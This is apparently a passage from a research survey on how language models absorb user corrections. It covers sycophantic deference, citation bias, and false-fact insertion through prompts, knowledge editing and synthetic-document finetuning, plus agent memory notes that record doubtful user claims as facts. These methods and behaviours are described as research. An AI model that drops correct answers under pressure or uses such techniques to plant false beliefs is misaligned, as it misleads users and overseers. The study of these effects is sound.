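In Tran's results, when the user simply stated an answer, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 70% of its errors if the user's answer was right and abandoned 65% of its correct answers if the user's answer was wrong. As with following a document, accepting such corrections improves accuracy only if enough of them are right. The break-even share is about 48%, or 0.65/(0.70 + 0.65), assuming each correction gives either the right answer to a question the model got wrong or a wrong answer to a question it got right.

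Qwen2.5-7B distinguished true from false corrections better when the user also objected, fixing 80% of its errors and abandoning 25% of its correct answers. Phi-4 did better still, fixing roughly 83% of its errors and abandoning roughly 6% of its correct answers. Some models can therefore reject many false corrections on trivia, where they have stored knowledge to compare with the user's claim. They would have less stored knowledge for checking a claim about a local deadline.

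More recent models show the same link between the two behaviours. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer. Half the suggestions would have corrected an error and half would have introduced one. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks better on a test of sycophancy, but it also rejected many valid corrections.

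System prompts warning against deferring to the user also made the models less likely to accept corrections from other sources, although the prompts mentioned only the user. Shapira and colleagues then set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in each of two small open models. The models gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer true corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Sycophancy and accepting true corrections therefore seem to depend on some of the same mechanisms.

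Whether clearing the conversation helps depends on where the error came from. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose questions that small models could answer correctly in two different wordings. They then pressed a false answer in up to four messages, the last of which appealed to authority. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer in 95.8% of cases and Qwen 3.5 9B in 55.4%. In a follow-up on 46 of Llama's cases, it answered correctly 16 times with the full conversation and 41 times in a new chat. A new chat did not fix Tran's persistent errors, because they came from the weights. Here, Llama could already answer the questions, and the error came from the conversation.

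Dutta and colleagues tried to automate this. Whenever a model reversed its answer, their software asked the question again in two fresh contexts. It kept the answer if both agreed and otherwise had the model abstain. Across two models, the number of false answers that persisted fell from 2 in 200 to none. But the number of right answers after genuine corrections also fell, from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh contexts left out the true corrections along with the false ones. If the model's stored date is 1 March, this procedure would discard the voter's correction to 15 March.

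### Citing an official source for the correction

A voter might add authority to the correction by writing "the electoral commission says it is 15 March". This would help the model tell true corrections from false ones only if it raised acceptance of true ones more than of false ones. Most of the evidence shows models becoming more willing to accept both kinds.

In their main experiment, Shapira and colleagues suggested only wrong answers to four models. All four adopted these answers more often when the prompt attributed them to an apparently credible source than when the user gave them as a personal belief. They also did so more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) likewise found that, across several languages,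 models objected less to false statements attributed to a textbook than to those attributed to a friend.

The models could not check these attributions. They were especially likely to adopt an answer returned by a lookup tool, but most were nearly as likely to adopt it when the user only said that the tool had returned it. A voter who misremembers or lies about the commission's page may therefore influence a model almost as much as the page itself would. An assistant with search can avoid this by fetching the page.

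Citations do not always make a claim more persuasive. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, a 2026 test of seven models, attached citations to true and false claims. Fabricated citations made every model more likely to deny true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Citations made the Llama, Claude and GPT models less likely to accept false claims, but made Phi-4 and the Gemma models more likely to accept them. One possible explanation is that some models treat a suspicious citation as a sign that the claim is false. If so, a voter who gives the right date with a garbled reference to the commission could be less likely to correct the model than one who gives the date alone. The prestige of the cited publication made no difference.

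A fabricated citation can support a wrong answer as well as it can a right one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests this with convincing but invented papers that support the right answer when the model was wrong, and a wrong answer when it was right. A model that judges only how authoritative the message looks cannot tell these cases apart.

Supplying the evidence itself helped more, but only partly. Dutta and colleagues took 115 cases in which three small models had adopted a false answer and tested how the models responded to further claims. By automated scoring, the models answered correctly in 110 cases after an unsupported true claim and in 114 when verified evidence accompanied it. After an unsupported false claim, they answered correctly in only 7 cases. Adding true evidence that contradicted the false claim raised this to 33, still less than a third of the cases.

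## Whether the model's stored knowledge changes

A correction or instruction changes the model's context but not its weights. Suppose the model first gives 15 March a probability of 0.2, and gives it 0.9 once the voter has supplied that date:

p(15 March | question; θ) = 0.2

p(15 March | question, correction; θ) = 0.9

The weights θ are identical in both lines, so in a fresh chat the probability goes back to 0.2.

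It is harder to say how the model treats the new date while the correction is still in place. It may use 15 March as it would use a date from its training, or it may repeat the date only when somebody asks for the deadline. In the second case, the assistant could give the right deadline and still tell the voter on 10 March that it is too late to register. It could also go back to 1 March as soon as somebody objects.

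### Belief depth and how to test it

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this property belief depth, meaning how far an inserted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They test it in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use the fact in tasks that are only indirectly related to it?
- Robustness: does the model keep to the fact when told to scrutinise it, or when somebody argues against it?
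- Internal representation: do the model's activations for the fact resemble its activations for true statements?

They tested 24 false facts, which they grouped by plausibility.

| Group | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 |
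| Events after the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. In most tests, the researchers inserted one fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods.

The first was a system prompt. For each fact, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts that were as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.

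The second was AlphaEdit, a knowledge editing method that changes a small part of the weights directly. It treats one layer of the network as a lookup table, in which a vector k for the subject (such as "registration deadline") retrieves a vector v for the answer. If W is the layer's weight matrix, then v = Wk. The method adds a matrix Δ chosen so that, approximately,

(W + Δ)k = v′ and Δk₀ = 0

where v′ stands for the new answer and k₀ for any of the vectors that other text produces. As a toy example, let W = (2, 3). The subject's vector (1, 1) retrieves 5, and another fact's vector (1, 0) retrieves 2. Adding Δ = (0, 3) changes the first value to 8 and leaves the second at 2. Slocum and colleagues used 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text to determine which vectors the edit should leave alone.

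The third method was synthetic document finetuning, or SDF, which trains the model further on machine-written documents that all take the fact for granted. The researchers generated 40,000 documents per fact, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The documents were about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and cost about $80 to write. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document, because otherwise the model brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

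### Used in related tasks, abandoned under challenge

With a system prompt or SDF, the model used most of the inserted facts in related tasks, but it used the egregious ones less. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests did not mention this claim but included tasks that depend on it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance.

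Another false fact was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked for the tuition revenue of courses combining psychology and finance, both the prompted and the finetuned model cited this invented effect as a reason for the courses' growth. The model edited with AlphaEdit did not mention it, and AlphaEdit generally did poorly on related tasks.

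The prompted model was much worse at maintaining a false claim when challenged. Kansas voters rejected an abortion amendment, but the models had been given a false version in which voters approved it by 52% to 48%. The researchers told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to "what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The finetuned model still said the amendment had passed. The prompted model said voters had defeated it and gave its real name, "Value Them Both", instead of the invented "Value the Unborn". The model edited with AlphaEdit also gave the true result.

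The researchers also asked the models to find what was false in a text that supported the inserted fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact in these tests too. Finetuned models mostly maintained it, except for some of the egregious facts, and often defended it with details from their training documents.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the inserted facts. They then applied it to the inserted facts. With both prompting and SDF, the probe mostly classified the inserted fact as true and the original fact as false, so by this measure a fact from a system prompt looked much like genuine knowledge.

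A stricter test did distinguish prompting from SDF. The researchers inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 facts they had not inserted. They trained probes to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, then tested them on the one left out. The probes classified the false facts inserted by prompting as false. With SDF, they missed all the false events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

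| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks | Mostly uses the fact | Mostly fails to use it | Mostly uses the fact |
| Scrutiny and debate | Often abandons the fact | Performs poorly | Mostly keeps to the fact, less so if egregious |
| Standard probes | Mostly resembles a true fact | Performs poorly | Mostly resembles a true fact |
| Stricter probes | Detect the false fact | Detect the false fact | Miss the most plausible facts |

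Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted model in some sense "knows" that the inserted statements are false. The model's behaviour when challenged is better evidence for this than the probe results, because a probe can separate two sets of facts for reasons other than truth. The researchers found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on how ordinary or surprising a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than normal web text.

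The challenge results also need careful interpretation, because the instruction to disregard false training is itself text in the context. A model that abandons the fact given in its system prompt may be following one instruction over another. But it could name the real Kansas amendment only because the true result was still in its weights, so the prompt had changed its answers and some of its reasoning while leaving the stored fact available.

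When the researchers supplied the same description of a fact in different ways, its effect on the answers also varied. Putting it in a system prompt changed the answers least, and returning it as a page in a simulated web search changed them most. A user's message had more effect the more confident and authoritative it was. An electoral commission's page might therefore influence an assistant more if the assistant fetches it than if the operator copies it into the system prompt. However, the pages in the simulated search were fictional and contained a full account of the fact instead of one line in a list of dates.

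### Whether true corrections behave the same way

The voter's correction is true, while all 24 facts in the main experiment were false. A true date might hold up better under challenge because it fits with everything else the model has learned. An opponent arguing against cubic gravity can point to many contradictions, but nothing in basic knowledge contradicts a deadline of 15 March. Slocum and colleagues found that plausibility mattered a good deal for SDF. On most of their measures, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained around 60% of the variation between facts.

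But if the model's weights strongly favour 1 March, the correct date, like the false Kansas result, is supported by the context but not by the weights. Someone who then insists on 1 March is arguing for the answer the model already has stored, so the model could abandon the prompted correction just as easily, even though it is right.

One of the appendix experiments comes close to testing a true correction. The researchers used a simulated web search to give the true version of a fact to models that had been finetuned to have a false version in their weights. This substantially reduced the share of answers that matched the false fact, so a correct document can override even a deeply inserted error while the document is in the context. The researchers then gave the original model, which had the true fact in its weights, a search result supporting the false one. For most kinds of fact, this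 changed its answers about as much as the true document had changed the finetuned models' answers, so the models responded to authoritative text whether or not it was correct.

The 20 true facts that the researchers inserted into Llama 3.1 8B served only as controls for the probes, so they do not show how well a true correction survives a debate.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to current systems. SDF worked at least as well on larger models as on smaller ones, and best on GPT-4.1, which was the most capable model in the study but is now well behind the leading systems. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens made little difference to facts inserted by SDF, and the model rarely changed its position while reasoning. The researchers did not run these tests on facts inserted by a prompt. A newer model that reasons longer might detect more often that a prompted fact contradicts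 its stored knowledge, which would help it reject false instructions but also make it more likely to reject true ones.

### How a correction can reach the weights

A developer who wants to build a voter's correction into the weights could use preference training, knowledge editing or finetuning.

Preference training compares two answers to the same question and adjusts the weights to make the better one more likely. When the aim is factuality, people or software choose the better answer by checking both against reference material. The Wikipedia method in *Verifiable by Design* is a variant that rewards quotation instead of checking facts. In direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, the loss for one pair of answers is

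L = −log σ(β · [log(p(g)/p₀(g)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))])

Here g is the better answer, b is the worse one, p is an answer's probability under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability before training, β sets the weight of the comparison, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the probability of "15 March" from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of "1 March" from 0.6 to 0.3. With β = 1, the expression in brackets is log 2 − log 0.5 = log 4, σ of that is 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

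Preference training needs a better and a worse answer, and a thumbs-down on "1 March" supplies only the worse one, so someone still has to find the right date. Even with both answers, the training rewards the model only for preferring one over the other on a single question. The model might learn 15 March, or it might mainly learn a style that graders like. Slocum and colleagues did not test preference training, so their results do not show whether a model that learned the date this way would use it to answer the question about registering on 10 March.

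Knowledge editing looks well suited to correcting a deadline, because the change fits in one sentence with a clear subject and answer. Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit a harder task. They split long descriptions into single-sentence claims and edited them one by one. Short claims lacked the context to connect them, while in longer claims the edit became partly tied to the surrounding words. Adding more rewordings of each claim did not reliably help. The poor results may therefore understate how well AlphaEdit would work on a single date. Still, if an edit changed the answer to the direct question but failed in related tasks, the voter would get the right deadline but might still get wrong advice. The edit could also have side effects on other facts.

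Finetuning needs much more text than one corrected conversation. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models typically began to give the inserted answer after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. For plausible facts, the researchers could use fewer documents and repeat them. Paraphrases of one description were enough to change answers to direct questions, but the model used the fact much more in related tasks when it was trained on different kinds of documents. A developer who trained on thousands of versions of "the deadline is 15 March" could therefore correct the model's answer about the date without correcting the advice that depends on it.

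Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) does not always affect related tasks, however. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes finetuning models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their behaviour on practical tasks or loosely related questions. These subjects involve attitudes as well as facts, which may partly explain the difference.

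Slocum and colleagues generated chats in which the assistant stated the false fact. Training on both sides of the chats worked as well as training on documents, but the usual practice of training only on the assistant's words had a weaker effect. A developer who trained in the usual way on the voter's conversation would train the model to produce the assistant's replies, including the original "1 March" unless somebody removed it.

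Labelling a training document as false does little to stop a model from believing its claims. The researchers added a notice to the top of every synthetic document saying that it was meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief in egregious falsehoods, but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. The models could recognise such documents as untrustworthy when asked directly, so the problem lay in what they learned from the text. If a developer keeps last election's deadlines in the training data with a note that they are out of date, the model may still learn the old dates.

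The apparent authority of the documents made little difference either. The researchers produced versions that cited well-known real people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and all three inserted the facts about equally well. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened the effect somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. Clear statements of the fact and consistency between documents mattered more. Naming the electoral commission in the training text is therefore unlikely by itself to make the model learn the date better.

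### Learned trust in a source tag

A source label can affect what a model learns if the label predicted correct information in earlier training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues demonstrated this with labels that had no meaning of their own. They finetuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings.

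The first stage of training used two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that acts as the source. Question-and-answer pairs used only the alias, for example asking what xyz did and giving the answer "queen". Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers and definitions with a second tag never did, so the model could learn which source was reliable.

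The second stage introduced new aliases for other people. It contained only definitions, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one, and this time all of them were correct. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those introduced with the reliable tag. It would have done equally well on both groups if it had ignored the tags. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs with different random strings and divisions of the people.

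When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name of the person behind an alias, the gap was larger. But a third tag, which the model had not seen in the first stage, did better than the reliable one, and they could not explain why. On that question, the result looks more like discounting a bad source than placing extra trust in a good one. When they trained the model on all the data in one stage, the reliable tag did better.

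The researchers also varied how well the tag predicted whether a definition was correct. When the tag was right half the time, it had no effect. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether the definition agreed with the questions and answers. It absorbed incorrect definitions from the mostly reliable source more than correct ones from the mostly unreliable source. An electoral commission that is nearly always right would be a good source for a model to trust, but the model would also be more likely to learn the commission's occasional mistakes.

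One possible explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training changes the weights. If g₁ is the gradient for a definition and g₂ the gradient for a question about the same alias, their alignment is

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

Alignment is 1 if training on a definition and training on questions about it would change the weights in the same way, and 0 if the two changes are unrelated. After the first stage of training, alignment was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag. Learning a reliably tagged definition therefore also tended to improve the model's answers to questions about it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this is part of the mechanism, but do not know what causes the alignment.

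The team reproduced the result with GPT-Neo, LLaMA2-7B and T5-3B, with questions about books and films, and in an image classifier. In the Pythia family, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters. The original researchers ran these repeats themselves, so they aren't independent confirmation. They also used artificial data, and the largest of these models is small by current standards.

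Slocum and colleagues later tested a related idea with more realistic documents, comparing credible institutions with invented ones, and found no strong effect. The two results are compatible because Krasheninnikov and colleagues first taught the model which tag was reliable, whereas Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever Llama had already learned about real institutions. In each of Slocum and colleagues' runs, all the documents also supported the same fact, so the model never had to choose between a good source and a bad one.

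A developer could in principle train a model to give more weight to information from an electoral commission by repeatedly pairing the commission's name with information that other training text confirms. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that the same process could also lead a model to give more weight to conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, if enough text appears to confirm them.

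### Correcting a fact and blocking an output

Whether a correction changes the model or only its answer has become a legal issue in Europe. On 20 March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint against OpenAI with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen, a private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a false story that a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons and attempting to murder the third. The story had his home town and the number of his sons right.

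The complaint relies on the accuracy principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" its model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggested a fine.

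Several remedies would stop ChatGPT from repeating the story, but they act on different parts of the system.

| Remedy | What it changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the saved conversation | The record of one answer | The model's tendency to produce the story |
| Blocking answers about the name | What users can read | The same weights, and no correct information for users |
| Searching the web before answering | The context | The same weights, which matter again if the model does not search |
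| Finetuning the model | The weights | Errors in related questions, if the change is shallow |

Most of the available evidence on what OpenAI did comes from noyb, its opponent in the complaint. According to noyb, Holmen contacted OpenAI and received a "template-answer". In the complaint, noyb also quotes OpenAI's general warnings that its output may be inaccurate, and treats them as an admission that its models cannot comply with the accuracy principle. But OpenAI warns only that errors can occur, which leaves open whether it could correct a particular one.

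By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had released a model that searches the web, and noyb accepted that this might make the false answer less likely. According to Dawn, noyb said that ChatGPT no longer identified Holmen as a murderer but that the false information remained in the system. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* gives a more cautious version, in which noyb argues that the information may still exist in the training data. Neowin asked ChatGPT the same question for its article *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, and ChatGPT listed business owners with similar names and said it was unsure whether they were the same person.

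None of this shows whether the weights still make the false story likely, because the better answers may have come from web searches. Testing that would require asking the model many times with search switched off. The story may also never have been in the training data. If the model put it together from patterns common in crime reports, there is no stored sentence to delete. The correction would then need to change the model's tendency to invent biographies for little-known people, and an answer such as "I don't have reliable information about him" would be adequate.

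Blocking is less satisfactory for ordinary errors. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes the Holmen case as noyb's second complaint against OpenAI, and Lomas (2025), in *Norway*, notes that earlier privacy complaints about ChatGPT involved errors such as an incorrect birth date. Blocking a false claim that someone was convicted of murder prevents most of the harm, but blocking a wrong birth date still leaves the user without the right one. A filter that blocks every answer containing the person's name would also remove correct information.

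Datatilsynet does not appear to have published a decision on the Holmen complaint, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI would have to change the model's weights, as noyb requested, or whether it is enough that ChatGPT no longer gives the false answer.

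## How far a correction carries to other questions and later sessions

Once the voter has corrected the date to 15 March, the correction can carry further in five ways, and each depends on something different.

| How far it reaches | A question that tests it | What has to carry the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | "How long do I have to sign up to vote?" | The conversation, or weights trained on varied wordings |
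| Facts that follow from it | "Can I still register on 10 March?" | The model's reasoning from the new date |
| Other topics for the same source | "What identification do I need at the polling station?" | A rule about the source, and access to the source |
| Later sessions | The same voter asks again next week | A saved note, or changed weights |
| Other users | A different voter asks the next morning | A shared prompt, document or rule, or changed weights |

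The fact "the deadline is 15 March" helps with the first two questions in the table but not with the one about identification. The rule "consult the electoral commission" contains no date, but it could help with the identification question and with the next election's deadline if the assistant can open the commission's pages.

Overgeneralisation means applying a rule where it does not belong. An assistant that has learned to consult the commission about voting might also search the commission's site for a candidate's tax record and report that no information exists. A fact can also be applied too widely. The date 15 March may be wrong for a neighbouring region and is probably wrong for the next election.

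Slocum and colleagues found that models use most prompted facts in related reasoning, so while a correction is still in the conversation, it carries over more easily to reworded questions and to questions about its consequences. Carrying it further, such as to later sessions, requires something that outlasts the conversation.

### Related facts after a change to the weights

A developer who trains the 15 March deadline into a model's weights would want the advice that depends on that date to change and everything else to stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test of the wanted changes, which it calls ripple effects. Prominent editing methods often failed to change related facts consistently, even though the test went no further than two links from the edited fact. MQuAKE, another 2023 test, uses questions that combine several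 facts. An example would be "What is the registration deadline in the city where the national museum is?", where the model has to identify the city before it can use the deadline.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, looked for unwanted changes in facts up to five links away from the updated one. They built a graph of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, in which two facts are linked if they share a person, place or thing. For example, the capital of France and the river that runs through Paris would be one link apart because both facts involve Paris.

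They then trained four open models on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France. Each false fact came with 150 questions and answers that stated it, and another 500 on other subjects to limit side effects. The training adjusted only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. At each distance from the false fact, the researchers asked up to 30 questions and calculated

flip rate = F / C

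where C is the number of questions the model had answered correctly before the training and F is the number of those it now got wrong. If a model had 25 right answers at some distance and lost 10 of them, the flip rate would be 40%.

Across all five distances, the flip rate was 21.3% for Gemma-4-31B, 33.6% for Qwen3.6-27B, 37.7% for Qwen3.5-2B and 52.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. In all four models, facts whose answers also appear in many other facts flipped more often. Confusion between similar names explains little of this, because pairs with nearly identical names made up less than 1% of the total, although their flip rate was 63.5%.

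In a separate set of updates to Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate fell only from 93.9% at one link from the false fact to 74.6% at five. The training may therefore have harmed the model's answers in general, including those unrelated to the false fact. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with 50 unrelated questions, and they treat stable answers to those as evidence against general harm. But another of their experiments points to it. After training on 100 false facts at once, Qwen3.5-9B lost 89.9% of its correct answers to questions that shared no person, place or thing with any of the updates. Gemma-4-31B lost 76.5% after one set of 100 false facts and only 9.3% after another, so the damage also depends heavily on what the model is trained on.

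The researchers reduced the damage by penalising changes to a small set of popular facts during training:

L = L(new fact) + 0.1 · Σ D(original model, updated model)

The sum runs over questions about the popular facts, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the fine-tuning by Schuster and colleagues. Protecting these facts lowered the average flip rate in Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0%, while protecting randomly chosen facts lowered it to 74.7%.

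Every trained fact was false and every changed answer counted as an error, so these figures do not show whether a model trained on a true correction would also correct the answers that depend on it. Training on a true date might also do less harm, since it contradicts less of what the model has learned. Still, a developer who trains a model on a corrected deadline should test unrelated answers as well as the deadline itself.

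### Corrections stored as rules outside the model

An operator can also store corrections in the software around the model instead of changing its weights. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. The table does not record some of the answers, such as the type of target a drug acts on, so the system has to derive them from other data in the table. The test has 1,500 questions that need these derived answers, in 31 families such as drug target class and dosing schedule.

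The system turns corrections into rules in four steps:

1. It groups the corrected values by question family and by the table column they came from.
2. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, writes a short program that reproduces the corrected values.
3. If there are at least six different values, the system holds back 30% of them. It accepts the program only if the program gets at least 90% right both on these and on the rest.
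4. It stores the program and runs it when a later question needs the same kind of value.

The researchers simulated an expert by giving the system the correct answers to 299 questions. From these it produced 24 programs, and it also stored 72 approved queries for selecting trials. They then tested it on the other 1,201 questions, using a score called F1. If P is the share of returned values that are right and R is the share of the right values that the system returned,

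F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The corrections raised the average F1 on the held-out questions from 77.9% to 84.9%. For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 80% give an F1 of about 85%.

When Roy Choudhury and colleagues repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. Memorising answers about particular trials could not explain this gain, so the programs had captured something general about how to derive the values.

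Every family in the held-out set had also supplied corrections, so the test shows transfer within families but doesn't measure transfer to new ones. Ten of the 31 families improved by more than one percentage point, and twenty changed by less than a point. Dosing schedule improved most, from 21.0% to 93.1%.

The remaining family, on drugs that block a growth factor called VEGF, fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system answered its 17 questions with a program learned for a neighbouring family. This overgeneralisation is easy to identify, but the check in step 3 may not catch it, because a program that is right about its own family can still be wrong about another. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert has to approve each program. That is practical because a person can read and delete a stored program, which is impossible with a rule spread across a model's weights.

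An election service could use the same approach. After a few corrections, a program might learn to take a voter's deadline from the row of the commission's table for the voter's region and the current election. It would then work for regions that nobody had corrected. If the service also used the program for candidates' filing deadlines, it would give the wrong date without indicating any uncertainty.

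The simulated corrections were always right, and no clinician used the system in the study. Real corrections from voters would include mistakes, and a program that reused them would repeat those mistakes to everyone who asked.

### Teaching a model when a rule applies

A model given a rule in ordinary language has to decide when to apply it. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a small open model, Mistral-7B, does this, using 100 pieces of feedback that apply only in some situations, such as an instruction to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. For most of the feedback, GPT-4 scored how much more closely the new answers followed it than the model's original answers did.

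| Method | Follows the feedback where it applies (higher is better) | Changes answers where it does not apply (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Preference training on relevant questions only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO, the researchers' method | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The prompt in the first row told the model to apply the feedback only where relevant, but the model still changed many other answers. When the model first had to reason about relevance, it made half as many unwanted changes, but it also followed the feedback less often where it should have.

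C3PO trains the model on three groups of questions. For a rule about consulting the electoral commission, "When does registration close?" would belong to the first group, where the rule applies. "Who was the first woman in parliament?" would belong to the second, which is superficially similar but outside the rule. The third group has nothing to do with the subject. The loss is

L = L(prefer the revised answer) + λ₁ · L(keep the answer, unrelated) + λ₂ · L(keep the answer, similar)

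The first term is direct preference optimisation, with the model's revised answer preferred over its original one. The other two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train the model to keep giving its original answers. GPT-4 writes the questions for the first two groups, so a user only has to supply one sentence of feedback.

The published examples of feedback are about style and format. Misapplying that kind of rule produces an annoying answer, but misapplying a rule about sources could produce a false one. The model is also old and small, and newer models may judge relevance better.

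*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method for deciding how widely to apply each piece of feedback before training on it. The model splits a user's message into parts and sorts them into three types. A "fix" is something every valid answer to the question must satisfy, and training makes it part of the model's normal behaviour. A "spec" is an optional refinement, and a second adapter learns to add it only where it seems relevant. The third type teaches the model nothing. In the paper's example, a factual correction is a fix, a request for a kitchen analogy is a spec, and an unrelated request for a poem is neither. Li and colleagues report strong results on two tests of learning from feedback.

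By these definitions, "It is 15 March" is a fix. "Use the electoral commission's information" is harder to classify, because it is about how to find an answer rather than what the answer must contain. Classifying a correction also doesn't establish whether it is true, so the model could accept a false date as a fix as easily as a true one.

### Notes that carry a correction to the next session

A saved note can carry a correction into later sessions without training, but it should give the region, the election and the source as well as the date. If it said only "registration deadline: 15 March", the assistant could repeat that date after the voter had moved to another region. *The Memory Trap* (2026) warns that a note can keep a preference or procedure but lose the conditions that limited it.

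*MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system from Huawei, tries to prevent this by classifying each correction before storing anything. A correction may concern only the current task, a particular kind of situation, or the long term. The system stores no new note for corrections that concern only the current task, and it stores situation-specific corrections with explicit conditions. A correction about a registration deadline would fit best in the situation-specific group.

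Saved notes can also preserve errors. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models as personal agents in two software frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each of 1,600 tasks, a simulated user made a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat, such as that throwing belongings away is never the right way to deal with a cluttered room. The software then deleted the conversation but kept any notes the agent had written. In a new session, the researchers asked three questions that did not mention the claim. After the claim about clutter, one agent was asked for a decluttering guide for a client and told the client to catalogue every item.

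Agents relied on the claim in later answers in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% where they had not. Saving the claim may not account for the whole difference, because an agent that saves a claim may already be more inclined to agree with it. But when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 percentage points. The newest models relied on the claims less often overall, but still did so more than twice as often after saving them (40.8% versus 16.8%).

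The agents also changed claims when saving them. In 38.8% of runs, the agent gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as a fact. In 25.0%, it left out who made the claim. A voter's "I think it's 1 March" could therefore reappear a week later as an established deadline. Saved claims also affected answers on other subjects, where reliance rose from 17.8% to 43.4%.

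The researchers then tried to reverse the effect, using only MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often later answers in the same subject area still relied on the claim.

| Correction between the two sessions | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
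| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Taking back the claim in conversation probably did less because the next session does not include that conversation, so it helps only if the agent also updates its notes. A request to edit the note directly targets the text that the agent will use in the next session. Across all subjects, two turns of requests to edit the note lowered reliance on the claim to 29.9% and 30.9%, slightly below the rates when the agent had never saved the claim (30.0% and 32.6%).

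Yet about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after the two turns of editing. This may be because the agent often added a correction beside the claim instead of deleting it. A strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as the editing.

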